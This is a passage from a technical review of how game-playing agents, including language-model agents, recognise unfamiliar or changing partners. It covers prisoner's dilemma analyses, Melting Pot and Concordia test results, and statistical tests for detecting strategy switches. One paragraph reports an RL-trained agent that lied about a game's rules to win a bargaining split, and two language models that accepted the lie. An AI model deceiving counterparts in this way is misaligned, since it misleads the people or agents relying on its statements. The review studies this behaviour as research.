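Suppose instead that the partner plays tit-for-tat for 50 rounds and then always defects. The agent again considers the mirror and the defector, and it cooperates from the start. By the end of round 50, the partner has answered cooperation with cooperation 49 times, and the odds in favour of the mirror are 9<sup>49</sup> to one. Each defection from round 51 onwards divides these odds by nine, so they are not even until the end of round 99. This is the same slow recovery seen earlier with a partner that changed halfway, but here it benefits the defector.

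The agent keeps cooperating all that time. Cooperating loses the agent 1 point and, if the partner is the mirror, raises the chance that the partner cooperates in the next round by 80 percentage points, which is worth 1.6 points. Cooperating therefore seems worthwhile as long as the probability that the partner is the mirror is above 62.5 percent. The agent loses a point in each round from 51 to 99, then defects in round 100 because no round follows. It ends the game with 1 point. If it had stopped cooperating after the partner's first defection, it would have ended with 49.

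Unlike the agent that froze its belief by defecting, this one receives useful evidence in every round. The mirror and the defector respond to cooperation in opposite ways, so each betrayal shifts the odds toward the defector. But the 49 earlier cooperative answers had already put the odds heavily in the mirror's favor.

The agent trained on the uniform memory-one pool reacts much sooner to the same partner. It keeps a separate count of what the partner does after defecting while the agent cooperated, and it has no such observations before round 51. By the end of round 54, the partner has defected again all three times, and the agent's estimate of the chance that it will return to cooperation has fallen to 1 in 5. The agent has not yet seen a mutual defection, so it still estimates a one-half chance that the partner will cooperate after one. Defecting now appears to lose less than cooperating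 and to be more likely to bring the partner back to cooperation. This agent therefore copes fairly well with a partner that starts defecting, although it mistook a reformed cooperator for an easy target.

Limiting how much trust can accumulate is another way to react sooner. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, designed an agent whose trust score rises after good outcomes and falls after bad ones but always stays between −1 and 1, so fifty rounds of cooperation cannot build up a lead like 9<sup>49</sup>. They tested it in 500-round games that included partners switching from cooperation to defection and the reverse. When partners turned to defection, the agent lost some rounds and then stopped cooperating. The published success rates cover whole games, so they do not show how many rounds the agent took to respond.

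Evidence on how fast language models detect a change in an opponent's strategy is weak. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) switched the opponent's strategy mid-game. In their results, the model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4, but they write in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly. The study also had only ten human participants.

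### Extortion of a frozen learner

A partner can also exploit an agent steadily, without a sudden switch to defection. Suppose the partner always defects after the agent defects, and cooperates three times in four after the agent cooperates. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 0.5 a round and the partner earns 1.25. If the agent always defects, both earn nothing. This is one of the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described. In the long run, the partner earns two and a half times as much as the agent, whatever the agent does.

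An agent that knew this policy exactly would cooperate, because 0.5 is the most it can get. So an agent that is exploited has not necessarily misidentified its partner.

The extortioner's 1.25 a round matches what Weis and colleagues' actor-critic exploiter earned against a frozen agent. With these payoffs, an exploiter can earn almost 1.5 from a perfectly informed agent if it returns cooperation just over half the time and always answers defection with defection. The agent would still earn slightly more than zero by cooperating, so a sensible agent might concede 1.25 a round.

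The predictive exploiter's 0.9 is even weaker evidence of extortion by itself, because it is below the 1 point that mutual cooperation brings and is compatible with anything from −0.45 to 1.05 for the other player. Weis and colleagues report that the exploiter took the larger share, which does suggest extortion. They suggest that the gap between 0.9 and 1.25 arose because either the frozen predictive learner was harder to exploit or the actor-critic method found a better exploiter.

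A better test of misidentification would freeze the exploiter as well, train a best response to it, and compare that policy's earnings with the victim's. If the two were close, the victim was responding about as well as it could to a bad partner. If the victim earned much less, it was misjudging the partner or responding badly to what it knew. Negative earnings for the victim would be enough to show one of these failures, because always defecting guarantees at least zero. Weis and colleagues report the exploiters' earnings, which are consistent with either explanation. There is more reason to suspect misidentification with the actor-critic exploiter, because its play is irregular.

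Refusing to be extorted makes sense if the exploiter is still learning. An agent that defects whenever its partner returns too little loses points in the current game, but gives the partner a reason to offer more in later games. The frozen agent could not change its weights to learn this response. When Weis and colleagues let two exploiters train against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With the actor-critic method, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

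Other experiments contain clearer examples of misplaced trust or needless concessions. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a bargaining game in which the rules of rock-paper-scissors decide which player has the more valuable role. An agent trained with reinforcement learning began to misstate those rules and claim that role. Two fixed language models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B, accepted the false claim and the division that followed from it. Knowing the truth would have given them a reason to refuse, whereas the victim of an extortioner gains nothing by refusing within a single game.

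In the game of Chicken, Poland and Hutter's Bayesian agent yielded to an opponent that it could have forced to yield. Both players get 0 points if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the player who yields gets 1. The opponent cooperated only after three defections in a row, so the agent could have defected for three rounds and then collected 4 points a round. It settled for 1 because it explored too little, which also kept it from cooperating with the partner that required three cooperative moves.

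### What each error costs

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, either error lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per round. The agent earns 0 instead of 1 if it defects on a partner that would return its cooperation, and −1 instead of 0 if it trusts a partner that always defects. The errors differ in how long they tend to last and how they affect the other player.

| | Defecting on a partner that would return cooperation | Cooperating with a partner that always defects |
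|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss per round | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on both players' combined points per round | 2 fewer | 1 more |
| Evidence that could correct the error | None while both defect, if the agent considers only the mirror and the defector | A defection in reply to cooperation in nearly every round |
| Total loss in the worked example | 68 points, from a reform at round 31 | 48 points, from a betrayal at round 51 |

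Mistaken defection is harder to escape than mistaken trust, because defecting keeps the agent from seeing evidence that its partner would cooperate. The damage can also be permanent. A grim trigger partner never cooperates again after a defection, and the partner in the opening example gives up after five rounds, so an agent that recognises its mistake later may have nothing left to gain. Mistaken trust ends as soon as the agent stops cooperating, and its earlier losses do not limit what it can earn afterwards. However, a hostile partner can choose when to betray the agent and can regain its trust to do so again, whereas a reformed cooperator has no reason to prolong the agent's mistake.

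How much risk the agent should take depends on the stakes. Let *g* be what each round of mutual cooperation earns over mutual defection, and ℓ what the agent loses by cooperating alone. Suppose both players have been defecting and *n* rounds remain. With probability *q* the partner would copy the agent's moves from now on, and otherwise it always defects. Cooperating once to find out, and continuing only if the partner responds, is worthwhile if

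$$q>\frac{\ell}{(n-1)\,g}$$

With *g* and ℓ both equal to 1 and 70 rounds left, the threshold is 1 in 69, or about 1.4 percent. If the agent lost 50 points instead of 1 when betrayed, the threshold would be 72 percent, and caution would be right in most cases.

When the stakes are low, a small difference in the probability of reform can change the decision. An agent should test its partner if it puts that probability at 3 percent, but not at 1 percent. With types that differ as sharply as the mirror and the defector, one defection in reply to cooperation lowers the probability from 3 percent to 0.3 percent. If the partner made that move before it reformed, the agent will skip a test that would have taken one point from its score and could have added 68.

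## What tests with held-out partners show

To measure how well agents handle unfamiliar partners, researchers test them after training with a held-out population, a set of co-players used only for testing. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model's score on images left out of training counts for more than its score on the training images.

Held-out partners may still fall within the support of the training distribution, as a new draw from the uniform memory-one pool does. An agent may therefore score well with them only because the test resembled its training.

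### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol that two later contests built on. The protocol separates a game's players from its substrate, which is the physical world and its rules. The focal population is the agents under test, and the background population is the held-out partners. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and fixes how many players come from each population.

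Agents may train on the substrate without limit, but they never meet the background population before the test. Their weights stay fixed during the test, although a recurrent network can still adapt within an episode. If *m* of the players are focal and *R<sub>i</sub>* is player *i*'s total reward, the per-capita score is the average expected reward of the focal players:

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

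In visitor scenarios, background players are the majority, so the score depends heavily on how the focal players treat strangers. The score in resident scenarios depends mostly on how the focal players treat one another, because they outnumber the background players.

Leibo and colleagues trained most background players with reinforcement learning, using artificial rewards for particular habits, such as collecting only one kind of object. For more complex partners, they trained several habits and wrote simple code to switch between them. They also provided two reference points for each scenario, an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" that trains directly on the test scenario.

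The agents in these experiments trained by playing with one another. Leibo and colleagues point out that such agents can do well in a test scenario only if their training play has explored behaviour similar to that of the background population, the partners they meet in the test. Nobody measured how much of that behaviour the training play had explored, so it is unclear which test partners behaved unlike anything the agents had met in training.

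### Partners that change sides

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates, and added a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. In three of that game's ten scenarios, the partner changes strategy. One partner cooperates for a while and then defects. Another defects at first but switches to tit-for-tat if the agent punishes it by defecting. The third does the same, but occasionally defects by accident after the switch. If nothing like them occurred in training, the last two are the kind of reformed cooperator whose switch depends on the agent's moves.

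Agapiou and colleagues plot the baseline agents' learning curves for each scenario, but their summary scores average over all the scenarios of a substrate. A simplified version of the game shows how such an average can hide the behaviour of interest. Suppose it has 20 encounters. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and if only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. The traitor cooperates ten times and then defects ten times. The persuadable partner defects until the agent has defected against it once, then cooperates once, and from then on copies the agent's previous move.

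| Agent's policy | Points with the traitor | Points with the persuadable partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 39 | 46 | 42.5 |
| Grim trigger | 39 | 23 | 31 |
| Best response to each partner | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Always-defect earns the maximum with the traitor, even though it doesn't respond to its partner's moves. On average it does almost as well as tit-for-tat, but the two policies do badly with different partners. Grim trigger, which Agapiou and colleagues recommend for playing against the traitor, earns 23 of a possible 60 points with the persuadable partner. It makes the same moves as an agent that has become certain it faces a defector, although it has no beliefs about its partner.

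### Scores from the eight-player games

The 2021 version includes an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, with numerical scores for every scenario. Players walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" objects. When one player fires a beam at another, the objects each has collected determine their moves. The payoffs are as above, except that defecting alone earns 4. The player who earns less in an encounter leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps.

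Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on this game, each in two versions. The selfish version maximises its own reward, while the prosocial version trains on the group's average reward. The table gives the range of scores across the three algorithms.

| Situation | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Exploiter | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with their training partners | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 | – | 0.9 |
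| One agent visits seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
| Two unconditional cooperators join six agents | 10.7–10.8 | 11.9–13.8 | 11.5 | 1.8 |
| One agent visits seven partners that retaliate after two defections | 33.3–52.3 | 7.5–10.1 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| One agent visits seven partners that retaliate after one defection | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 | 36.8 | 5.4 |

In training, the prosocial agents earned almost three times as much as the selfish ones, about what one would expect if the prosocial agents cooperated and the selfish ones defected. With retaliating partners, the selfish agents instead earned roughly three to six times as much as the prosocial ones. These partners cooperate until they have suffered one or two defections, then defect on everybody for the rest of the episode. Leibo and colleagues had expected that the best strategy with them would probably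 be to cooperate until near the end.

The selfish agents probably did this by defecting. They earned between a quarter and two fifths less when their partners did not forgive one defection than when they did, and this would hardly have mattered if the agents had cooperated. The exploiter's score fell in the same way. Defection may score better here than the designers expected because a defector who meets a cooperator stays in the game while the cooperator has to leave. So a selfish agent could score well without recognising what kind of partner it faced.

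The prosocial agents' low scores are also poor evidence of misidentification. They did worst with unconditional cooperators, the partners they had the least reason to misjudge. Describing the later version, Agapiou and colleagues mention that "cooperate" objects run short when many players collect them, which makes it hard for a cooperative visitor to score well. The agents' scores also depended on who was in the majority. When two unconditional cooperators joined six focal agents, the prosocial agents came out ahead.

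Misplaced trust can't explain all of the low scores that one prosocial algorithm got with held-out partners in another game, the stag hunt. Hunting stag earns 4 if the other player does the same and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 2. The algorithm scored 41.6 in training but 2.4 when it visited a population of hare hunters, where its selfish version scored 26.4. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to prosocial agents having learned only to cooperate. But the same agent also scored only 16.4 when it visited stag hunters, who deserve trust, while the selfish version scored 34.1.

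The scenarios that come closest to testing a reformed cooperator are in the game *Clean Up*, where apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Three focal agents join four partners that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. Leibo and colleagues predicted that if these partners ate first, an agent resembling grim trigger would immediately take them for defectors and retaliate.

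All six kinds of agent scored 14 to 32 percent lower when the partners ate first than when they cleaned first. But the exploiter, which had trained on each scenario separately, scored 42 percent lower, so the scenario where partners eat first is probably harder for any agent. Relative to the exploiter's score, all six did better in that scenario. The comparison gives no sign of the predicted mistake but doesn't rule it out, particularly since the selfish agents had earned nothing in training and so had little chance to learn how to treat partners who clean.

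### Adapting to partners in purely cooperative games

In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021) tested agents that fit the definition of a meta-learned agent more closely. They trained recurrent networks with a pool of partners in two games where both players want the same outcome. In the lever game, each player picks one of five levers at every step, and they score a point if their choices match. The partner repeats a pattern of three levers, such as 1, 4, 5. In the other game, the partner sees which of five landmarks carries a reward and sends one of five signals, and the agent must work out which signal stands for which landmark.

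The networks differed in what they received at each step. In the lever game, with ten unseen partners and 50 steps per episode, the average scores were:

| Extra input to the network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Previous action and previous reward | 36.2 |
| Previous reward | 23.6 |
| Previous action | 7.8 |
| Neither | 7.0 |

In the signalling game, the network with both inputs scored 34.4, where random choice would score 10 and an agent that knew the partner's pattern would score 50. Charakorn and colleagues conclude that the agent needs the reward to judge whether its current strategy suits its partner.

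A score of 50 is a demanding standard because an agent has to spend some steps learning its partner's pattern. If its only feedback is whether the levers matched, an ideal learner would find each of the three levers by elimination, miss twice per lever on average, and score about 44. The best network fell roughly 14 points short of 50. About 6 of those points were unavoidable without already knowing the partner, and the other 8 were lost to imperfect learning or play.

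Charakorn and colleagues then changed the partner every 50 steps, although the agents had trained with only one partner per episode. The agents adapted to each new partner, but more slowly than to the first. The researchers think this is because training had rewarded adapting only once. The agents also played steadily for 500 steps in the lever game and 2,000 in the signalling game, after training on 50-step episodes.

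This is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that an agent with no experience of changing partners must stay committed to its first judgement. But the lever game makes recovery easy. A partner that repeats a fixed pattern never departs from it by chance, so a single mismatch proves that the agent's current belief is wrong. The partner's moves also don't depend on the agent's, so acting on a wrong belief can't hide the evidence against it, as steady defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

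Performance with unseen partners also improved as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 10, 15 and 20. In a further experiment, Charakorn and colleagues chose training partners from only part of the range of possible behaviour, so some patterns were common and others never appeared. The agents' scores with unseen partners fell significantly in both games, but their training scores did not suffer, so the problem cannot be detected from training scores alone. The two-page abstract gives no figures for the fall, which is consistent with the results on prediction tasks for networks trained on a narrow range.

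### Ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the results of a later contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for Melting Pot. The final phase tested the entries on 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per scenario for most entries and 20 for the weakest. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention.

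Tešić and colleagues used these labels to replace each entry's single score with a profile. They started with 16 labels, removed duplicates, and kept the seven whose presence went with lower scores. Their model predicts an entry's score on a scenario as

$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

where δ<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the scenario demands skill *j* and 0 otherwise, and θ<sub>j</sub> is the entry's ability in that skill. The base chance ρ takes the ability's place when the scenario does not demand the skill. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 has a predicted score of 0.70 on a scenario with no demands. If the scenario demands one skill in which the entry's ability is 0.5, the prediction falls to 0.37. Because the model multiplies the terms, strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another.

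High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, which means much of their advantage came from scenarios that demanded none of the seven skills. Some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions than some high-scoring ones. The winning entry used a policy hand-coded for particular substrates. Tešić and colleagues suspect that this entry and some of the learning agents did well by specialising in situations where cooperation brought no advantage.

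Forgiveness is the skill most relevant to a partner that has stopped defecting and begun to cooperate, but the entries did not differ significantly in it, perhaps because few scenarios demanded it. Tešić and colleagues also could not allow for differences between substrates, and for several entries the labels predicted scores poorly. Even when a profile of this kind shows that an entry scores badly where forgiveness is necessary, it can't show whether the entry failed to notice that its partner had changed or noticed and kept retaliating.

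### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report a similar contest, held in 2024, for agents built on language models. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. The agents interacted in ordinary language in five settings: a reality show with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. Another language model acted as game master and determined the outcome of each action.

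Every agent used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams supplied the code around it, which could manage the agent's memory, do calculations or check its reasoning. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with different partners. Most test partners offered opportunities for cooperation, but the organisers included some uncooperative groups to see whether the agents would adapt.

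The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Results varied widely, with an average close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these abilities that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the baseline.

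Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final test, which Smith and colleagues think may reflect overfitting to the public scenarios. The final test changed the time, place, number of players and partners all at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the partners alone. Agents also lost track of their goals, and the model, Gemma 2, sometimes produced irrelevant output. Gemma 2 is far weaker than current models, so these scores are a poor guide to how agents built on newer ones would behave.

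*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that retrieves records of how teammates and opponents behaved and uses them to adjust its own network. The agent outperformed earlier methods with unseen partners in Melting Pot and two other environments. But the tests varied the environment and the task as well as the partners' strategies, so here too the better scores may not come from better recognition of partners.

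### What a low score can mean

An agent may score badly with a new partner because it misidentifies the partner, because it plays badly even when it understands the partner, or because nobody could do well with that partner. General skill strongly affects scores. In the 2021 tests, V-MPO had the best average score of three algorithms and an actor-critic method had the worst. In 2022 the actor-critic method came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a component that rescales rewards during training, which V-MPO already had in 2021 but the actor-critic method lacked.

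Normalised scores can also mislead when the reference agents perform poorly. In *Coins*, a game where players can take each other's coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked strong by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In several other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which inflated ordinary agents' normalised scores.

A better experiment would compare three scores with the same partner. Let *V* be what the agent earns, *V*<sub>told</sub> what it would earn if it knew the partner's policy, and *V*<sub>best</sub> what the best response earns. Then

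$$V_{\text{best}}-V=(V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{told}})+(V_{\text{told}}-V)$$

The first bracket measures poor play and the second measures the loss from not knowing the partner. If *V*<sub>best</sub> is no higher than the payoff for always defecting, the agent has nothing to gain from cooperating with that partner. Melting Pot uses an exploiter to estimate *V*<sub>best</sub>, though the estimate can be too low.

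Even an ideal learner loses some points while finding out who the partner is, and the second bracket still includes that loss. In the lever game it is about 6 points. Misidentification should produce a larger loss, along with confident but wrong forecasts.

Telling an agent its partner's policy can be difficult. An agent trained without such information can't use it, and a second agent trained with it may learn to play differently, as happened for Weis and colleagues. Their predictive learner allows a cleaner control, because an experimenter could replace its forecasts of the partner's moves with the partner's real probabilities and change nothing else. A language model can be told the policy directly, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4.

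### Reading beliefs and varying the distance

Researchers need to measure the agent's beliefs directly, because different beliefs can lead to the same moves. The sentence-by-sentence readouts from a reasoning model are one such measurement. For a network that makes no explicit forecasts, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the partner's type from the network's internal state. A probe that must choose among the training types will assign the partner to one of them even when the network represents the partner as something new. A safer method is to have the probe forecast the partner's next move, both after the agent cooperates and after it defects, and to compare these forecasts with the partner's actual policy.

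The three explanations then predict different results for an agent that scores badly:

| Explanation | Forecasts of the partner's moves | Score with the partner's true policy supplied | Score of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Confident and wrong | Much higher | High |
| Poor play | Roughly right | Still low | High |
| A partner nobody could cooperate with | May be right | Still low | Low |

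The partner's own score can also help show which mistake the agent made. In the prisoner's dilemma, wrongly defecting on a willing cooperator lowers the partner's score, while wrongly cooperating with a defector raises it. Leibo and colleagues recommend recording the partner's score for other reasons.

Testing partners at several distances from the training pool would show where recognition starts to fail. For example, in the hundred-round game where mutual cooperation earns 1 a round, a partner could defect for *T* rounds and then copy the agent's previous move. When *T* is 0, this is tit-for-tat with an opening defection, and when *T* is 100, it is always-defect. Both are in the memory-one pool, but partners with *T* between 0 and 100 generally are not.

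An agent that defects until the turning point and cooperates from the next round on earns 98 − *T* points, for *T* up to 98. It earns 88 points if the partner turns after 10 rounds, 68 after 30 and 8 after 90. Raw scores would therefore fall as *T* rises even for an agent that recognised the change at once, so it is more useful to compare the share of available points that agents earn. An agent that earns little even when *T* is 0 plays badly against ordinary tit-for-tat. If it earns nearly all the points when *T* is 0 but almost none when *T* is 10, and still treats the partner as a defector in its forecasts after the turning point, misidentification is the likely cause.

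## Detecting that no known type fits

An agent can use Bayes' rule to find the most likely type on its list, but it needs a test of absolute fit to find out whether the partner's type is on the list. This test checks separately whether each type could plausibly have produced the partner's moves. If the test rejects every type, the agent has evidence that the partner is of a new type.

The partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time clearly fails such a test. After 30 cooperations and 20 defections, the posterior favours the friendly type by 3.5 billion to one. But the friendly type predicts 5 defections in 50 rounds, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.1, so 20 defections is about seven standard deviations too many. The unfriendly type predicts 5 cooperations, and 30 is nearly twelve standard deviations above that, so the agent should reject both types.

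The test can raise doubts before 50 rounds have passed. With this partner, the distance from the friendly type's prediction after *n* rounds is about √*n* standard deviations on average, so it reaches three after nine rounds. Four defections in nine rounds would have a probability of only 0.8 percent under the friendly type. The posterior takes about 11 rounds on average to reach 99 percent, so the test can raise doubts about as early as the posterior becomes confident.

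### Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test

Counting defections works here because the friendly type predicts the same rate in every round. Most interesting types change their predictions with the history, and standard tests of fit usually assume independent observations from a single distribution. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed a test for any type that gives a probability for each move. After every round, the agent does the following:

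1. It draws a move at random from the probabilities that the type gave for that round, and adds the move to a simulated record. These probabilities depend on the real history, so the simulated moves answer the same situations as the partner's moves.
2. It scores the partner's record and the simulated record by how well each matches the type's predictions, and takes the difference.
3. It draws more simulated records in the same way, 50 of them in the main experiments, and compares each with the first simulated record. The results show what differences to expect if the type is right.
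4. It fits a skew-normal curve to these differences. This is a bell curve that can lean to one side, as the differences often do early in a game.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the partner's difference by the height at the peak, and rejects the type if the ratio is below 0.01.

The ratio is a cautious substitute for a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the type were right. On a symmetric bell curve, the ratio falls to 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre, where the usual two-sided p-value is 0.0024.

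In symbols, the difference after *t* rounds is

$$T=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{k}w_k\left[z_k(a^{\tau})-z_k(\hat a^{\tau})\right]$$

where *a*<sup>τ</sup> is the partner's first τ moves, *â*<sup>τ</sup> is the first τ simulated moves, and the *z<sub>k</sub>* are scores with weights *w<sub>k</sub>*, normally equal. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores. For the partner with 30 cooperations in 50 rounds, tested against the friendly type, they come out as follows:

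| Score | How the agent calculates it | This partner | Average for the friendly type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*<sub>1</sub> | Probability of each actual move divided by that of the likeliest move, averaged over rounds | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| *z*<sub>2</sub> | One minus the average gap between the probability of the actual move and that of a move drawn from the type | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| *z*<sub>3</sub> | Overlap between the frequencies of the actual moves and the average predicted frequencies | 0.70 | 0.97 |

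Using several scores is safer than using one because two different policies can look the same on any single score. No known score distinguishes every pair of policies.

The first experiments used "random behaviours", which choose each move from a fresh random set of probabilities and ignore the other player. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, and the tested hypothesis was correct in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision in nearly 100 percent of time steps, whether there were 2, 10 or 20 possible actions. It did very poorly at rejecting wrong hypotheses when it used *z*<sub>3</sub> alone, because the long-run frequencies of any two random behaviours become the same. Combining *z*<sub>2</sub> with *z*<sub>3</sub> worked badly when there were many actions.

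We can learn little from these figures about a hundred-round game. A test that was wrong in each of the first 100 steps and never afterwards would still be 99 percent accurate over 10,000 steps.

The second set of experiments used 78 different two-action games and three kinds of partner that react to the other player: leader, follower and trigger strategies; evolved decision trees; and evolved neural networks. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses but was inconsistent at rejecting wrong ones, and changing the scores made no difference. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy explain that the test is passive. It uses whatever evidence the agent's own play produces, so it can't reject a hypothesis that is wrong only about how the partner responds to moves the agent never makes. When the agent moved at random instead, accuracy improved greatly, especially for decision trees. It stayed fairly low for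 neural networks, some of which differed from the hypothesis only very slightly.

For the same reason, an agent that always defects can't use the test to notice that a defecting partner has started to copy its moves.

An agent usually plans with a weighted mixture of types, so the mixture needs testing too. Albrecht and colleagues point out that any set of types, together with the agent's beliefs about them, is equivalent to a single type whose predictions are the average of the types' predictions, weighted by those beliefs. The agent can therefore apply the same test to the mixture's predictions.

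### How old evidence hides a change

The partner that defects for 50 rounds and then always cooperates is harder to catch. By round 60 it has cooperated ten times. A partner of the unfriendly type, which cooperates with probability 0.1, would average 6 cooperations in 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Ten is only about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, and the unfriendly type would produce ten or more in about 7 percent of such games. But the probability that it would cooperate in all of the last ten rounds is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion.

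The change even improves the apparent fit at first. By round 50, a partner of the unfriendly type would be expected to have cooperated 5 times. This partner has not cooperated at all, which would happen only 0.5 percent of the time with that type. Five rounds later, the expected number is 5.5 and the actual number is 5.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's statistic is even less sensitive to late changes, because it averages the score differences from every stage of the game, and the earliest moves contribute to all of them. With *z*<sub>1</sub> or *z*<sub>2</sub>, the last ten moves of this history carry 1.6 percent of the total weight, compared with 17 percent in a plain average.

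A test that uses only recent rounds reacts sooner, but an agent that repeats any test after every round has many chances to reject a correct type. The next table compares five rules for rejecting the unfriendly type. The first four reject it when the partner has cooperated so often that an unfriendly partner would reach that count less than 1 percent of the time. False alarms are the average number of times a rule starts to reject, over 100 games of 100 rounds, when the partner is of the unfriendly type.

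| Rule | Cooperations needed after round 50 | False alarms per 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Too many cooperations in the whole history | 13 | 10 |
| At least 7 in the last 20 rounds | 7 | 5 |
| At least 5 in the last 10 rounds | 5 | 6 |
| At least 3 in the last 5 rounds | 3 | 42 |
| 3 in a row | 3 | 9 |

In the opening example, the partner gives up after five rounds of one-sided cooperation, so the agent must respond within four. Only the last two rules are fast enough. Requiring three in a row avoids most of the false alarms of the five-round window, but a reformed partner that occasionally defected would keep breaking the run.

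False alarms matter more when real changes are rare. If one in a hundred unfriendly partners reforms, the ten-round rule produces about six false alarms for every correct one.

Short windows are also worse at detecting a steady mismatch. For the partner that cooperates 60 percent of the time, the evidence against the friendly type keeps growing when the test uses the whole history, but in a ten-round window it averages about three standard deviations however long the game lasts. An agent could run both tests, but it would then have to interpret disagreements between them, as with the partner that changes after round 50. Ten rounds after the change, the whole history rules out the friendly type but not the unfriendly one, while the last ten rounds do the opposite.

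Either test is less likely to reject a broad pool of types. In the opening example, the partner's first four cooperations have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the unfriendly type, but 1 in 124 under the uniform memory-one pool. Most of the surprise under the pool comes from the first cooperation, which had a probability of 1/31. The next three had probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, because the agent updates its forecasts as the partner keeps cooperating. An agent that checked for surprises in every round would often find one this large in games with ordinary memory-one partners.

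### Trials with partners that change

Several programs have used recent evidence to detect a change of partner. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) tested one, BPR+, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. BPR+ keeps a library of opponent strategies with a best response to each, and updates its beliefs about them from the rewards it receives. It keeps every belief above zero so that a discarded strategy can return. In each round it calculates how probable the last seven rewards were under each known strategy. If the average probability is below 0.8 for all of them, it treats the opponent's strategy as new and starts to learn it.

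That threshold suits the experiment, where the opponents followed deterministic strategies, but it would be too strict for noisier types. If an agent applied the same rule to the moves of a partner of the friendly type, a single defection in seven rounds would bring the average down to 0.79, and more than half of all seven-round windows contain at least one defection.

BPR+ started with tit-for-tat in its library but not always-defect. When its opponent switched from tit-for-tat to always-defect at round 100, BPR+ detected a new strategy and had learned a best response by about round 160. When the opponent returned to always-defect at round 300, the strategy was already in the library, and BPR+ took only about three rounds to respond.

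Detection also depended on the direction of the switch. In 100-round games with both strategies in the library, BPR+ detected a switch from tit-for-tat to always-defect within three rounds. It never detected the reverse switch unless it occasionally tried other moves. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and an agent always given the opponent's current strategy averaged 2.0 points a round. BPR+ averaged 0.99 without the extra exploration and 1.67 with it.

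Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploration Strategy Facing Non-Stationary Agents*, call this effect shadowing. Their algorithm, R-max#, addresses it by assuming that any move the agent has not tried in a given situation for a set number of rounds might earn the highest possible reward. The agent then tries the move again and learns whether the response has changed.

*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes another program, DriftER, which tracks its own prediction errors. It estimates its error rate from all its predictions so far and calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for that rate. If the upper end of the interval rises for several consecutive rounds, DriftER discards its model and learns a new one. Requiring more consecutive rises makes the program slower to respond but less likely to mistake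 a partner's occasional slip for a switch in strategy. If a partner slips one time in ten, for example, the probability of three consecutive slips starting at a given round is one in a thousand. Old rounds still affect the size of each rise, but they can't stop a run of new errors from causing DriftER to replace its model.

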